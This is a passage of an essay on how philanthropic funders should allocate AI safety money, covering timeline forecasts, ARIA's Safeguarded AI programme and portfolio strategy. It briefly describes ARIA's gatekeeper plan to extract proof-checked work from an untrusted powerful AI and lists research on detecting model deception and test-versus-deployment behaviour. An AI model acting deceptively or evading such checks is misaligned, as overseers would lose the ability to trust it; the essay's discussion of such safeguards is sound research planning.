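Other outside assessments have been limited by time or by what researchers publish. One donor's *2017 AI risk literature review* compared organisations mainly through their published articles and tried to judge whether ordinary AI researchers would have written the same papers anyway. That is a good question, but the method can't assess private research such as MIRI's 2017 project. *GiveWell for AI safety* tried to compare the cost-effectiveness of AI safety groups, as GiveWell does for charities. Its author spent about 20 hours on it and expected that 100 hours would have led to quite different conclusions.

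Evaluators could learn more if they recorded their expectations before donations were made. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* (2026) describes a trial with 18 AI safety proposals from groups that were seeking money at the end of July 2026. For Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI models, the forecast was about whether a leading AI company or a government safety institute would document using those tools in an official evaluation. Citations and attention on social media didn't count. The trial included forecasts for each group receiving none, part, or all of the money it wanted. Only one of these will happen to each group, so the results can show whether the forecast for that case was accurate but not how much difference the donation made.

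## How long can a funder wait when AI is advancing quickly?

The case for patient funding assumes that results will still be useful when they arrive. LIGO took about forty years to detect a gravitational wave, and the detection would have been worth just as much ten years later. Alignment research has an unknown deadline, after which results come too late to affect the first very powerful AI systems. In Manso's model, trying a new method is worthwhile only if enough rounds remain to apply the lessons of the first trial, and nobody knows how many rounds alignment researchers have left.

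### Forecasts of the deadline

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario "AI 2027", sharply shortened its AI timelines. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. This means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

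Lifland and colleagues take their main evidence from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7.

In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks people are reading too much into this. METR studied how far AI is automating AI research, and its findings don't show that the resulting systems will soon beat experts in fields where data is harder to collect. Anthropic may also have given its researchers more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration. And staff estimates of how much AI helps them may be far too high. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made Anthropic's researchers seven times faster, the company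 would rather lose 98% of them than its best models. OpenAI's median researcher would give up only 40% of a team's staff to keep the newest models, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. However, OpenAI asked them to compare the newest models with the older GPT-5.2, so their answers leave out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a much more cautious view from a panel of AI experts surveyed in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The institute defined AGI as affordable AI that outperforms strong professionals in nearly all non-physical work. If AGI arrives by 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying the 80% and 25% medians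 gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039.

Panels like this one have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that professional-grade forecasters did worst and AI experts did better but still expected too little progress. In the institute's own survey, for example, experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

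The AI Futures Project's forecasts have been unstable, though. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's estimate of when AI could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's forecasts had hardly changed. At that point, even its most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that the group inferred from METR's report in November.

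These are all forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and the deadline for alignment research could fall earlier or later than the dates they give. If a company needs six months to build a new method into its training, researchers have to finish six months before the company trains the system that matters. The deadline could fall well after the first superhuman AI researcher if the next steps take a long time, which Tadepalli thinks is plausible.

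### A quick project and a slow one

Suppose a funder can afford only one of two projects that cost the same. Project A will finish within a year, before any likely deadline, and has a 10% chance of success. Project B will take four years and has a 25% chance of success, but its results will be useful only if the deadline is more than four years away. If *p* is the probability that the deadline is that far away, B's chance of producing useful results is 0.25 × *p*, which is higher than A's only if *p* is above 0.10/0.25, or 40%.

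The choice also depends on whether AI tools can shorten B to two years. B then needs a better than 40% chance that the deadline is more than *two* years away, which is easier to meet. Here are three funders with made-up but plausible beliefs, where the one in the middle gives equal weight to the other two:

| Funder's view | Chance the deadline is over 2 years away | Chance it is over 4 years away | A's chance of paying off | B's chance if it takes 4 years | B's chance if it takes 2 years |
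| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expects powerful AI soon | 45% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 11% |
| Undecided | 71% | 55% | 10% | 14% | 18% |
| Expects it much later | 97% | 90% | 10% | 23% | 24% |

The undecided funder should choose B even if it takes four years. A funder who gave the cautious view only 30% of the weight would still put *p* at 41%, just enough to favour B. So taking short timelines seriously doesn't automatically rule out slow projects.

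The published forecasts lead to opposite answers. On the expert panel's figures, *p* is at least 80%, so B is at least twice as good as A. If the deadline is AI that beats top experts, *p* is at most 35% even at the top of the AI Futures Project's range, and B's chance of paying off is below 9%, lower than A's. But on that forecast A might also be late, since it could finish as late as December 2027. To match A, B would then have to be in time only 40% as often. For example, if A had a 60% chance of meeting the deadline, B would need a 24% chance.

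A funder who expects AI to speed up alignment research also has to account for how much it speeds up AI development. If the tools that halve B's duration also halve the time until very powerful AI, a four-year deadline becomes a two-year deadline, and B is no more likely to finish in time. AI makes slow alignment projects more attractive only if it speeds them up more than it speeds up AI development, or if the funder's forecast of the deadline already includes the faster development.

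The 40% threshold also depends on A and B costing the same. If B cost four times as much as A, and four projects like A existed, the funder could pay for all four instead. They would have a 34% chance of at least one success if their chances were independent, and B would then be the worse choice however far away the deadline was.

### How ARIA changed course

The British agency ARIA has had to rethink its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme because AI advanced faster than its staff expected. ARIA published the original plan in early 2024. David Dalrymple, the programme director, wanted to show that people could get useful work from a powerful AI without having to trust it.

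People would first write a mathematical model of, say, an electricity grid, and a specification of what counts as safe, such as an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome. A powerful AI in a secure facility would then design a controller for the grid and write a proof that the controller met the specification. A much simpler program would check the proof. ARIA hoped that successful examples would help persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" of this kind.

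The plan had three technical areas. TA1 would build the mathematical languages and software, TA2 would develop the machine learning needed for AI to use them, and TA3 would apply the results to areas such as energy and clinical trials. For TA2, ARIA (2025) offered to pay up to five teams for three and a half months while they wrote full proposals. It then opened a competition in June 2025 for a single £18 million award, with a deadline of 1 October.

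ARIA stopped the competition shortly before the deadline. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model over the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that he now thought general models would soon supply many of the capabilities the winning team would have developed. He told colleagues he would probably choose no winner. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the competition immediately, and the chief executive agreed.

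ARIA then reconsidered the applications, which were meant to show that AI could be deployed much more safely through gatekeepers than through a general-purpose chatbot. It concluded that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make dangerous AI openly available, so it dropped a planned second phase of applications to physical systems. It let all the first-phase projects finish on schedule and considered extending a few that had done exceptionally well. It didn't change the contracts of the teams building the tools. Dalrymple later became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, became its director.

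In May 2026 Ammann published a new thesis, and ARIA moved the £18 million into the tools and made cybersecurity the first application. Ammann wrote that the plan changed because AI was progressing faster and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA now aims to make society more resilient, for example by helping AI agents write software with machine-checked proofs that it is secure.

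The new thesis also reuses an old label, which makes ARIA's announcements easy to misread:

| Part of the programme | Label in 2024 | What happened | Label since May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tools for writing models and checking proofs | TA1 | ARIA expanded it | TA1 |
| Machine learning | TA2 | ARIA cancelled it before making the £18 million award | None |
| Applications | TA3 | ARIA dropped the second phase and turned to cybersecurity | TA2 |

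ARIA both cancelled TA2 in 2025 and invited applications for TA2 in 2026, but these were different projects.

Stopping the competition before the award was much cheaper than stopping a new organisation after a year, but the teams still lost some of their work. ARIA also gave up the organisation it had wanted, a nonprofit with exceptional security and a board that put the public interest first. Better general models wouldn't provide one. ARIA had allowed applicants up to 40 pages for questions about the organisation and only 10 for the technical ones. Dalrymple's explanation covers the machine learning well, but it doesn't show that such an organisation was unnecessary.

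### When the world makes research unnecessary

ARIA stopped the competition before anyone had started the research, because it expected the results to arrive anyway. A funder should distinguish this reason for stopping from a failure of the research, because the two lead to different decisions about the people involved. A funder learns something about a method, and perhaps about the team, when the method fails, but almost nothing about either when a general model overtakes the team. In the second case, the same people may be the best candidates for the next problem.

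A funder can judge whether research is failing by comparing its results with what the team predicted, but to judge whether it is obsolete, the funder has to compare those results with what would happen without the grant. Suppose a specialised model could verify 60% of the programs in some test by the end of 2027, and today's general models can verify 20%. If general models will reach 55% by then anyway, the grant adds only 5 percentage points, rather than the 40 suggested by a comparison with today's models. If general models will reach 60% a year later, the grant mainly brings the result forward by a year, which may be very valuable just before the deadline and worth little if the deadline is decades away.

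ARIA already asked for most of this comparison in its competition. Applicants had to propose measures of success, test off-the-shelf tools on them, and predict how their own work and general AI progress would change the scores over two years. Any funder of technical work could ask for the same forecast, ideally with separate figures for progress with and without the grant.

ARIA dropped the applications even though nobody else was about to supply them, because it no longer believed they would have the effect it wanted. The nuclear-powered bomber similarly lost its purpose. Researchers can do everything they promised and still fail to produce the payoff if the funder was wrong about how other people would use the result.

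Funders could also use expected obsolescence as an excuse to drop any difficult work, because it is easy to say that AI will soon do it. A funder that stops work for this reason should write down which capability it expects from general models and by when, then check whether they have it by that date. Work on problems that can get worse as models improve, such as sycophancy, is much less likely to become unnecessary.

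### Should funders still pay for slow theory?

One argument for giving less money to long-horizon theory is that its results will probably come too late. Researchers took more than five years to find the first partial repair for AI debate, and someone still has to turn a theorem into a method companies can use. MIRI gave up its main project in 2020 partly because it feared finishing too late. If the AI Futures Project's forecast is right, a theory project that starts today has about a year to change how anyone builds very powerful AI.

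Supporters of theory can reply that the deadline may be much further away, and that AI may speed up theory more than other research. AI can already prove hard theorems when someone states them precisely, and it can work on many at once, whereas an experiment on a large model still needs a lot of computing power. ARIA expects AI agents to do much of the proof writing, and it kept its "long-horizon technical bets" on theory in the new thesis, although the programme ends in 2027. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed at least eleven theory projects as active and seven as closed, though some of the closed ones may have reached their planned end.

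But if AI will make theory much faster, a funder might do better to wait. Suppose a theory project would take four years at today's speed, and AI will double that speed in a year. A team that starts now will do a quarter of the work in the first year and the rest in another year and a half, finishing after two and a half years. A team that waits a year will finish after three years. The first year of work brings the result forward by only six months. If AI made theory ten times as fast, the first year would bring it forward by only five weeks.

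This favours spending money now on work that AI won't speed up. Someone has to decide which theorems are worth proving and whether their assumptions fit real systems, and learning to do this takes time. Coefficient Giving's grant for a mathematicians' institute makes sense on this view because it would bring top mathematicians into the field before their judgement is most needed. The grant would be a worse bet if they needed several years to become useful.

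Coefficient Giving also has a team, which Claire Zabel launched in 2025, that works out what to do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. Its other AI teams each cover a subject and hedge across different timelines, and the head of its AI safety grantmaking thinks most of their work is worth doing even if timelines are long.

A funder can avoid a bad compromise between short and long deadlines by giving each to a separate team. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to be one year or eleven years away. Staff who planned for the average of six years might choose five-year projects, which would finish too late for the one-year deadline and be needlessly rushed for the eleven-year one. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He objects both to plans that need more time than that and to plans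 with no fallback if AI takes longer. Because one project can rarely satisfy both objections, a funder needs separate teams to do so in most cases.

### How often to review a grant

In April, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling every four to four and a half months. At that rate, task length would grow about two and a half times in six months and 40 to 64 times during a two-year grant. A funder who reviews a project only at renewal could easily spend a year funding work that a general model has overtaken.

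Judging the research itself every three months could lead a funder to stop most of its good projects. In the earlier example, the funder had 20 good projects and its reviews were correct 70% of the time. If it held four reviews a year and stopped a project after any negative review, only about 5 of the 20 would survive the year, assuming the reviews' errors were independent. Quarterly reviews would probably also be less accurate than yearly ones, because reviewers would have only three months' work to judge.

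Funders can avoid this by reviewing outside developments more often than they review the researchers. Every three months, staff could spend an hour or two per project checking whether general models have caught up, whether the result would still arrive in time, and whether anyone would still use it, without asking the grantee to write anything. Reviewers could judge the research itself once a year, or when the team reaches a conclusive result. Theory may need longer between reviews, while engineering can work in much shorter cycles. For example, ARIA has its new cybersecurity teams work in eight-week sprints, with a separate team attacking what they build.

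The quarterly check should rarely end a project by itself, because forecasts change often. Dalrymple changed his mind after four or five models in a row beat his expectations, which is a better reason than one surprising release. The funder should also count only the time a project still needs. If Project B is on schedule after two years, it has two years left, so it may be worth continuing even if the current forecast would have been a good reason not to start it.

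Some events are important enough to justify a full review at once:

| Event | What the funder should ask |
| --- | --- |
| A general model reaches the project's target without using its methods | Does the project still add anything? |
| Strong new evidence moves the likely deadline by a year or more | Which projects can still finish in time? |
| An assumption about how companies or governments will behave turns out to be wrong | Would success still make AI safer? |
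| Companies or governments agree to slow AI development | Which slow projects are now worth starting or extending? |
| Someone refutes a central claim or removes a known obstacle | How much has the chance of success changed? |

METR's report on Anthropic would have been a good reason for such a review in November 2026, even for a funder who later agreed with Tadepalli. Funders should hold a review just as quickly after an agreement to slow down, because a funder who reacts only to bad news about the deadline will keep cutting slow projects and never restore them.

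Reviewers should also know that they can stop a process already under way. Dalrymple expected to reject every application for the £18 million, but said it "didn't occur to me" to call off the competition until a colleague suggested it.

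## How should the money be spread across approaches?

A funder can judge every grant sensibly and still end up with a poor portfolio, because grants that look reasonable individually may all fail for the same reason. This matters most to funders who expect most of their grants to fail.

### Hits-based giving

In hits-based giving, a funder makes many bets that will each probably fail, hoping that a few large successes will justify them all. Holden Karnofsky, one of the two people who then approved Open Philanthropy's grants, made the case for it in 2016. Suppose one $1 million grant is certain to prevent 500 deaths, and another of the same size has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Karnofsky considered them equally good, since each prevents 500 deaths on average, and suspected that much of the best philanthropy looks like the risky one. One example was the Rockefeller Foundation's research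 on crops, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution in farming.

Karnofsky concluded that a funder looking for hits shouldn't require strong evidence, a high chance of success or agreement among experts, because the best opportunities may lack all three. The funder should let the few people who know a subject best make the decisions, and accept that outsiders will often think it overconfident.

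But a funder with bad judgement can say the same things, and its failures will look the same. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* proposed a study of how often such bets succeed and offered $1,500 to have it carried out.

A string of failures is some evidence that a funder chooses projects badly, but the evidence builds up slowly. Suppose a good hits-based funder picks projects with a 10% chance of success and a bad one picks projects with a 1% chance. The good funder would have ten failures in a row 35% of the time, and the bad one 90% of the time. Someone who started out thinking the two equally likely should put the chance that the funder is good at 28% after ten straight failures, and at about 5% after 30.

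Alignment funders can't wait for 30 final results, but they can check earlier steps. Suppose the good funder's projects each have a 50% chance of passing a first test, such as another group reproducing the result on a larger model, and the bad funder's each have a 20% chance. With ten projects, the good funder would see three or fewer pass 17% of the time, and the bad funder would see this 88% of the time. Three or fewer passes would therefore count against a funder about twice as strongly as ten final failures, and the evidence would arrive years sooner. The test is only useful if passing it makes the payoff more likely.

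A funder can also compare its grants with projects it turned down. If the rejected projects did just as well with other funding, the funder's judgement probably isn't adding much. The funder should also look at why its projects failed. Ten failures could be bad luck if their causes differ, but a shared cause suggests that the funder made one large bet without noticing.

### Bets that fail together

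Ten independent bets with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance of at least one success. That chance is lower if all ten rest on one assumption that is 50% likely to be true. If each bet succeeds 20% of the time when the assumption holds and never when it doesn't, its overall chance is still 10%, but the chance of at least one success falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or about 45%. Adding more bets that rest on the same assumption can never raise it above 50%.

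| Ten bets, each with a 10% chance | Chance of at least one success |
| --- | --- |
| All independent | 65% |
| All rest on one assumption | 45% |
| Five rest on one assumption and five on an unrelated one | 56% |
| Five rest on an assumption and five on its opposite | 67% |

Funders do best when they split their money between projects that rely on opposite assumptions. One of the assumptions must be true, so some of the projects will always have a chance. For example, a funder could back some projects that can only succeed if powerful AI arrives late, and others that will finish soon enough to help if it arrives early.

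A funder can also use these numbers to estimate the value of variety. If nine bets already rest on the same assumption, a tenth raises the chance of at least one success by only 1.3 percentage points. An unrelated bet with a 2.4% chance of success would raise it by the same amount. So a funder can reasonably back an approach that its advisers think is a quarter as likely to work as the popular one.

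This argument assumes that one success is enough. If making AI safe requires at least two methods to work, the ten bets on one assumption have a better chance than the independent ones (31% compared with 26%), because their successes tend to occur together, as their failures do.

Many approaches to alignment share assumptions:

| Assumption | Research that depends on it | Research that depends on it less |
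| --- | --- | --- |
| The first very powerful AI will work much like today's language models | Interpretability, and most training methods and tests | Mathematical theory about reasoning and goals in general |
| A model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer | Monitoring that reasoning for signs of deception | Detectors that read a model's activations |
| Models behave the same way in tests as in real use | Benchmarks, and methods that researchers judge by them | Machine-checked proofs about software |
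| People or weaker AIs can judge pieces of a stronger AI's work | Debate, and using AI to do alignment research | Limits on what an AI has access to |

Nearly all of this research also depends on AI companies adopting the results. A funder can find such assumptions by asking applicants what could make their work useless even if it achieved its goals, then counting how many give the same answer.

Funding separate research groups won't necessarily produce a variety of approaches. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* points out that many scientific problems, and many of the possible strategies for attacking them, are public knowledge. Ten groups that read the same papers may well choose the same strategy.

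### Trying several approaches at once

*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) studies when the US Air Force should pay for competing projects. It finds that this is most worthwhile when the Air Force wants a large advance, nobody knows which design is best, and a prototype costs little compared with the finished system. The Air Force can then use prototypes to learn which design to develop fully.

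*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) reworks an example that Nelson published in 1961. A prototype fighter costs $10 million and takes 20 months. The design has a 40% chance of being good, in which case finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise, finishing it takes another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force finishes a good design if its tests reveal one, and otherwise finishes a bad one.

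| Prototypes | Expected total cost | Expected time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | $90M | 58 months |
| Two at once | $88M | 51 months |
| Three at once | $91M | 46 months |
| Four at once | $96M | 44 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80M | 66 months |

Testing two prototypes at once is cheaper and faster than testing one, because spending an extra $10 million often saves the Air Force from finishing a bad design. Scherer showed that testing prototypes one after another, which Nelson hadn't considered, is cheaper but slower. Testing three at once is worth the extra money if each month of delay costs more than about $650,000.

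Alignment researchers have a deadline, so their funders should usually value each month saved highly and fund several approaches at once. This works well for training methods, which a team can test on a small model before paying for a large one. It works less well for theory, because a funder could pay for five theory projects for a year and still not know which was best.

A funder can try approaches in batches, rather than all at once or one by one. Scherer modelled research in which each attempt had a 1% chance of success, and found that spreading attempts over two rounds was substantially more profitable than making them all in the first. A third or fourth round made little further difference.

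Early rankings can also be wrong. In 1942 American officials were backing five ways of producing material for an atomic bomb, at an expected cost of about $100 million each. According to Scherer, the ranking of their apparent prospects changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Officials cancelled the centrifuge plant in November 1942, but centrifuges later became the preferred method in poorer countries. A funder that drops an approach after an early test should therefore record why, in case a later advance removes the problem.

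### Which approach to try first

A funder that can afford only one approach at a time has to choose which to fund first. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, imagines an organisation looking for a cheaper way to make a product. It can develop two technologies, Alpha and Omega, but will use only the better one. Alpha costs 15 to develop, takes one period (say, a year), and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two years, and has a 20% chance of saving 240, but otherwise saves nothing.

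The project with the best average result isn't always the one to try first. At an interest rate of 10% a year, developing only alpha is worth 55.5 and developing only omega is worth 19.7, but the organisation should start with omega. If omega works, the organisation never has to pay for alpha, and it can still develop alpha if omega fails. Starting with omega is worth 56.3, slightly more than the 55.9 from starting with alpha.

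Weitzman proved a general rule for such choices. The organisation works out each option's "reservation price", the guaranteed reward that would be exactly as attractive as trying the option. It tries the option with the highest reservation price first, and stops once it has found a reward higher than the reservation price of every untried option. Omega's reservation price is about 58 and alpha's is about 56. An organisation that had already developed alpha and got 55 should therefore try omega, but one that had got 100 should stop.

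The rule favours long shots because the organisation can always ignore a bad result and use something else, so only an option's good outcomes affect its place in the order. For all-or-nothing projects that would achieve the same thing, the rule simplifies to starting with whichever has the highest chance of success per dollar. A funder could apply this to several proposed ways of catching the same kind of lie.

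Weitzman acknowledged that the rule assumes unrelated options, one project at a time, no abandoning a project midway and no fixed deadline. Alignment funders can't count on any of these conditions. If the organisation in the example had only two years, starting with omega would leave no time for alpha and would be worth 19.7. Developing both at once would be worth 55.9, slightly more than alpha alone. A funder with a close deadline may therefore do better to run a long shot alongside a safer project than to start with the long shot alone.

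### Starting many projects and dropping most

*Fostering breakthrough technologies* (Vilkkumaa et al., 2015) compares two aims a funder might have. A funder that wants the highest average value from its projects should pick a smaller set at the start and fund them for a long time, while one that wants as many exceptional projects as possible should start a large number and abandon most of them later. The conflict between these aims is greatest when the funder knows very little at the start but learns a lot soon afterwards.

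Suppose one project in ten is exceptional, and a funder can pay for 12 project-years of work. It could fund four projects for three years each, with a 34% chance that at least one is exceptional. Or it could fund eight for a year and continue the best two for two more years. If the funder can always recognise exceptional projects after one year, the chance of finishing at least one rises to 57%. If it chooses the two at random, the chance falls to 19%. To finish as many exceptional projects on average as it would by funding four for three years, the funder would have to keep an exceptional project half the time, compared with a quarter of the time if it chose at random.

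Nintil objects that researchers won't propose slow work if they expect funders to drop it early. This could cancel out the benefit of starting more projects. In the example, suppose half of the exceptional projects are slow and researchers don't propose them, so that only one application in 20 is exceptional. Even with a perfect review, the funder would then have a 34% chance of finding an exceptional project, so it would have gained nothing by starting eight.

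A funder could reduce this problem by announcing two kinds of grant. Projects that produce clear evidence within a year could compete for continued support, while a smaller number of slow projects could be funded for a guaranteed term. But the guaranteed grants would attract people who want to avoid scrutiny, so applicants for them should have to explain why a one-year result would be misleading.

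### Where the money and people go

By late 2024, Open Philanthropy had published $28 million in technical AI safety grants for that year, with 68% of the money going to evaluations and benchmarks. Most of those grants came from a single call for proposals about benchmarks, so the figure is a poor guide to spending today. Critics complained that better tests wouldn't make any system safer. A member of the funder's staff replied that tests can show people what a model is able to do, which might persuade them to pay for safeguards.

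Spending has since grown and broadened. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team made over $150 million in grants in 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page by MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. That year, the funder expected to spend about $40 million over five months on a call for proposals covering 21 research areas.

The newest breakdown by type of research counts papers instead of money:

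| Type of research | Share of AI safety papers in 2020 | Share in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding models, including interpretability | 56% | 33% |
| Attacking, defending or constraining models | 18% | 60% |
| Agent foundations | 18% | 1% |

The 2020 shares are unreliable because there were few papers that year. The table may also undercount theorists, who often publish on forums instead of at conferences. A smaller share doesn't necessarily mean less work, although the field would have had to grow about thirtyfold for the number of agent foundations papers to stay the same.

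Rough headcounts also show that few people work on theory. An estimated 100 to 200 people work on reverse-engineering neural networks, and at least 100 work on safeguards such as classifiers that block dangerous requests. Only 5 to 10 work on proofs that a safety method would succeed given enough data and computing power, and about three work on the "learning-theoretic agenda", which aims for a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents.

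Funders shouldn't try to make these numbers equal. Experiments cost more than theory, and MIRI's years of work on agent foundations produced little. But most of the popular research assumes that very powerful AI will resemble today's models, so the argument for funding some long shots that don't depend on that assumption applies. AI companies also fund a lot of work on training methods and safeguards because they need it for their products. A philanthropist who funds one more project of that kind may be adding to the many that already depend on the same assumption, even if it is the first in their own portfolio.

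### Depending on one funder

Coefficient Giving provided roughly 70% of what the main philanthropic funders of AI safety gave in 2025. Mid-2026 estimates put its share for this year at a little over half, even though its own giving is more than doubling. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists several other funders that are growing quickly. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, has already tripled its giving, and the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic plans to give up to $100 million. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, is also starting to fund AI safety.

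When one funder has most of the money, its limits can hold back the whole field. Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, acknowledged that having too few grantmakers had constrained its funding for a year or two. He added that when staff looked for opportunities they had missed, they found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that about 30 of Coefficient Giving's staff now work on AI safety grants. If they commit $1 billion this year, each will be responsible for over $30 million on average.

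More funders would save some good projects, but at a price. Suppose 20 of 100 projects are good and every funder judges projects correctly 70% of the time:

| Funders who could each back a project alone | Good projects funded | Bad projects funded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 14 | 24 |
| Three, with independent judgement | 19 to 20 | About 53 |

The two extra funders pay for five or six more good projects and about 29 more bad ones, so each additional good project costs about as much as six grants. A hits-based funder should accept that if a good project is worth far more than six grants. It should be more careful with research that could do harm, such as work that might make dangerous AI more capable, because a project that two funders reject as too risky could still get money from the third.

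The benefit also depends on the funders being independent, and separate funds can share donors. Lightcone Commons, a fund announced in 2026, gets its initial money from Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, among others. Tallinn also pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Moskovitz is one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors. The new fund can add different people to judge grants, but it doesn't protect the field if one of those donors loses interest.

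Having several funders helps protect a grantee. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists several principal supporters, so the group could survive losing one. But if those supporters all relied on the same assessment of its research, they might all stop funding it at the same time.

### Small grants, large organisations and regranting

One way to divide the money is to identify the best researchers and give them nearly all of it. In *Research Funding as a Decision Problem Under Heavy-Tailed Uncertainty*, Sorzano and Pueche-Granados (2026) tested funding rules on about 4,400 researchers from 20 institutions. They used each person's publications and citations over five years to allocate money, then scored the allocation by how well the recipients did over the next five years. The lottery that scored best funded only five people.

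Sorzano and Pueche-Granados conclude that a funder who wants variety has to choose it as a separate aim. But they used a scoring rule in which a researcher's tenth million is as useful as the first, which makes concentration look good almost automatically. Suppose a leading team has a 10% chance of success with $10 million and 15% with $20 million, and a second team has an 8% chance with $10 million. If their chances are independent, splitting $20 million evenly between them gives a 17% chance of at least one success, compared with 15% if the leader gets it all. So a funder can have good reason to spread its money even if it cares only about results.

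Alignment funders use several structures for this:

| Structure | Example | Suits | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Many small grants | Long-Term Future Fund, $5,000 to $200,000 each | Newcomers and first tests of an idea | Staff have little time to check each grant |
| A few large organisations | Resolution, $160 million | Expensive experiments and long-term jobs | A few leaders decide which approaches survive |
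| Regranting | Manifund, about $100,000 per regrantor to start | Opportunities that only specialists hear about | Regrantors may favour friends and colleagues |
| A panel of judges | Survival and Flourishing Fund, about $380,000 per organisation | Groups that experts disagree about | Judges work part-time and may share assumptions |

The Long-Term Future Fund has historically made 100 to 200 grants a year with part-time staff equivalent to about one full-time employee. That allows 10 to 20 hours per grant, and less once time spent on rejected applications is counted. As of April 2026, the fund was looking for new leaders and hadn't published any updates about its grants since early 2024. Cheap grants are a good way to run many early tests, but others can't learn from the tests unless the results are shared.

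In regranting, a donor's money goes to individuals who each have a budget and choose grants on their own. Manifund handles the payments and asks donors to put 5% towards its costs. Its 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025. With another $2 million, Manifund would start 10 to 15 people with $100,000 each, then give more to those who make promising grants. With $5 million, it would give $200,000 each to 15 proven regrantors and $50,000 each to 20 others.

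Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better spent than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. This is plausible because specialists hear about small opportunities early. In 2023, for example, the regrantor Joel Becker learned that Rob Long, an expert on AI consciousness, was unsure whether to ask AI companies for help with his research. Becker paid $7,200 for five weeks of Long's time so that he could do the research instead of applying for jobs. A large foundation would struggle to notice such a case, let alone investigate it at a reasonable cost.

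But Manifund makes this argument while asking for donations. It also says that many of its best regrantors have worked at leading AI companies. They understand the research, but they may share their employers' assumptions about which approaches are worth trying. Manifund now wants company employees to contribute some of their own money, which would make them spend more carefully but wouldn't make their views more varied. To get more varied views, Manifund would have to choose some regrantors because they disagree with the others.

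The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a group of part-time recommenders. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* counts 89 organisations that the fund recommended for funding in 2025, with 86% of the roughly $34 million going to AI. How such a fund combines its recommenders' opinions affects how varied its grants are. If it averages their scores, an approach that only one recommender believes in will usually go unfunded. If each recommender controls part of the budget, that approach can get a grant, but so can a project that one recommender has misjudged.

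These structures can work as stages. Small grants and regranting can pay for many cheap tests, as in Nelson's example, and a large funder can then back the most promising projects. Timaeus roughly followed this path from a $143,000 regrant to joining Resolution. But if only one funder can afford the expensive stage, an approach it doesn't believe in will stop there, even if many small funders liked it. A second large funder with different advisers could therefore do more to keep approaches varied than another dozen small ones.

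## How can a funder keep a long bet accountable?

Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. According to Resolution, $108 million of it is a base, and the other $52 million depends on how well the organisation hires and how much computing it needs. Neither condition depends on research findings, so Resolution could receive the full amount even if it discovered nothing.

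Resolution wants the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, but it admits that the field is short of experienced researchers. Coefficient Giving's conditions hold back a third of the money so that it doesn't pay for staff who never arrive. The two organisations may also have agreed on other terms in private, but neither one's announcement explains how anyone will decide whether the research is working.

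That decision could involve far more than $160 million. Resolution initially set out to raise $100–150 million. It is preparing to raise at least ten times as much if it can show that it is successfully exploring many lines of research in parallel.

### What Resolution would count as success

In its launch announcement, Resolution describes a set of research bets, "all of which could fail". If any of them worked, people would have better reasons to believe, before training a superintelligent AI, that it will behave well. Resolution also wants to find and publicise obstacles that show alignment is hard, and it stayed outside the AI companies partly so that it could more easily raise the alarm.

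This gives the staff less reason to hide bad news, but it also makes failure hard to define, because they could present a series of methods that don't work as evidence that alignment is hard. A funder therefore has to distinguish a demonstrated obstacle from a lack of progress.

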